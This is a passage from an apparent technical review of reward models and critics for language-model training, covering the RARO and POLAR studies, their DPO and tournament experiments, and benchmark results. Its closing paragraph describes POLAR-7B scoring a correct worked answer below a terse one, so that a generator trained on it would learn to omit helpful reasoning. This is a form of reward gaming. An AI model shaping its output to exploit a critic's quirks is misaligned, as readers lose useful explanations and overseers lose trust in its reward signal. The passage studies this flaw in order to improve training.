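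For poetry, the reward for a tie was only 0.5, no more than the critic would get on average by guessing. This may have helped make training unstable, with the rewards of both critic and generator swinging back and forth. Cai and colleagues compare the problem to adversarial training in other fields, where a powerful critic can come to rely on temporary quirks of the generator.

They also tried a method close to SPIN, with three rounds of DPO in which the expert's answer was always preferred to a fresh sample from the model. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model scored between 32.8% and 36.9% after each round, worse than with imitation alone. On poetry, the smallest model's quality score was 53.7 after imitation, then 48.6, 10.3 and 29.3 after the three rounds. Evidently, always preferring the expert's answer can make a model worse even when the rejected answers are fresh samples. They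 used β = 0.1, a value at which SPIN's formula predicts severe overshooting, but didn't investigate the cause of the poor results.

### Choosing between two answers from the same model

RARO also tests the central claim about references. Its critic was trained only on pairs of an expert's answer and a generator's, so if the claim is right, it should be poor at separating two answers from the same generator. Cai and colleagues had the critic choose the best of 16 answers from one generator in a knockout tournament, with each match decided by a majority vote of four verdicts. Accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model, from 47.5% to 57.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest.

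The critic could clearly distinguish between samples in useful ways, but its training on references may not fully explain this ability. In tournaments with the same settings, answers from the untrained 3-billion-parameter model improved by about as much, from 39.4% to 49.7%, while those from the smallest untrained model got slightly worse. A language model that can partly solve a problem can already judge some answers to it.

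The critic was also much less useful on poetry. After a tournament, the largest model's win rate against the original poems was still 25.0%, and its quality score rose only from 77.3 to 79.2. Training against human poems had greatly improved the generator, but the critic could hardly pick out the generator's better poems, as judged by GPT-5. This result is closer to what the argument against references predicts, although choosing between poems is hard for any critic.

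### POLAR: learning to recognise the source

The critics so far pick up source cues as a side effect. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, train one called POLAR to recognise the source on purpose. They take the opening of a text and draw two language models at random from a pool of 184. The first model writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second writes one, B. The critic reads A₁ as a reference, and learns to score A₂ above B by minimising

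−log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B) ).

Each model is as likely to be drawn first as second, so a critic that always favoured one model's style would be right only half the time. It has to compare each candidate with the reference. Which model wrote an output may also indicate its quality. Of the 184 models, 78 were checkpoints from a single model's training, and these presumably differ more in ability than in style.

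The second stage uses 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people ranked. The best answer becomes the reference, and the critic learns to score the second-best above the worst. According to the paper's main text, one model wrote all three answers, but according to an appendix, most prompts came with two answers from public data sets, and a strong model, such as GPT-4o, wrote the third.

To separate the effects of the two stages, Dou and colleagues trained other critics without the first stage, including some without references. In the accuracy test, the critic is given the best of three answers and chooses between the other two. For the reinforcement-learning test, they used each critic to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training.

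| Critic's training | Accuracy, 1.8B critic | Accuracy, 7B critic | Benchmarks, 1.8B critic | Benchmarks, 7B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source recognition, then human ranking (POLAR) | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Human ranking with a reference | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human ranking without a reference | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.6 | 59.7 |

When trained only to recognize an answer's source, the smaller critic was 66.3% accurate, about the same as a simple measure of how similar each answer's text is to the reference (65.5%). Most of the critic's performance on this test therefore came from training on human rankings. The first stage added almost nothing, and being able to see a reference helped much more.

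In reinforcement learning, however, the first stage, source recognition, added about 3 points with the smaller critic and 2.4 with the larger one. As with RewardBench 2, benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to how useful a critic would be in training. Source recognition took 912 GPUs about 175 hours for the larger critic, while the human-ranking stage took 16 GPUs half an hour.

POLAR also did better than existing reward models with up to ten times as many parameters. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 47.4 to 56.3, while the best competing reward model, with 72 billion parameters, raised it to 49.6. But during reinforcement learning, POLAR compared each answer with one from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The other reward models had not trained with references and did worse when given them, so their reported results are without references. The strong answers don't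 fully explain the improvement, since training InternLM3 to imitate them directly left its average at 56.4, no better than before.

These results suggest that source cues can be useful as well as misleading. A critic that learns "this source always wins" can't use that rule to compare two samples from the same model. POLAR's first stage teaches the more general skill of judging how closely an answer resembles a given example, and the developer can then choose a good example. The critic learns from people's rankings which resemblances matter.

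However, POLAR-7B can still give a correct answer a low score when it shows working that the reference leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference states only that there are three. POLAR-7B gives −1.3 to a reworded version of that sentence and −9.5 to a near copy that says two, so it weights correctness above similar wording. But it gives only −6.5 to an answer that spells out the word, counts correctly and concludes that there are three. A generator trained on these scores would learn to leave out its working whenever the reference does, even if readers would find it helpful.
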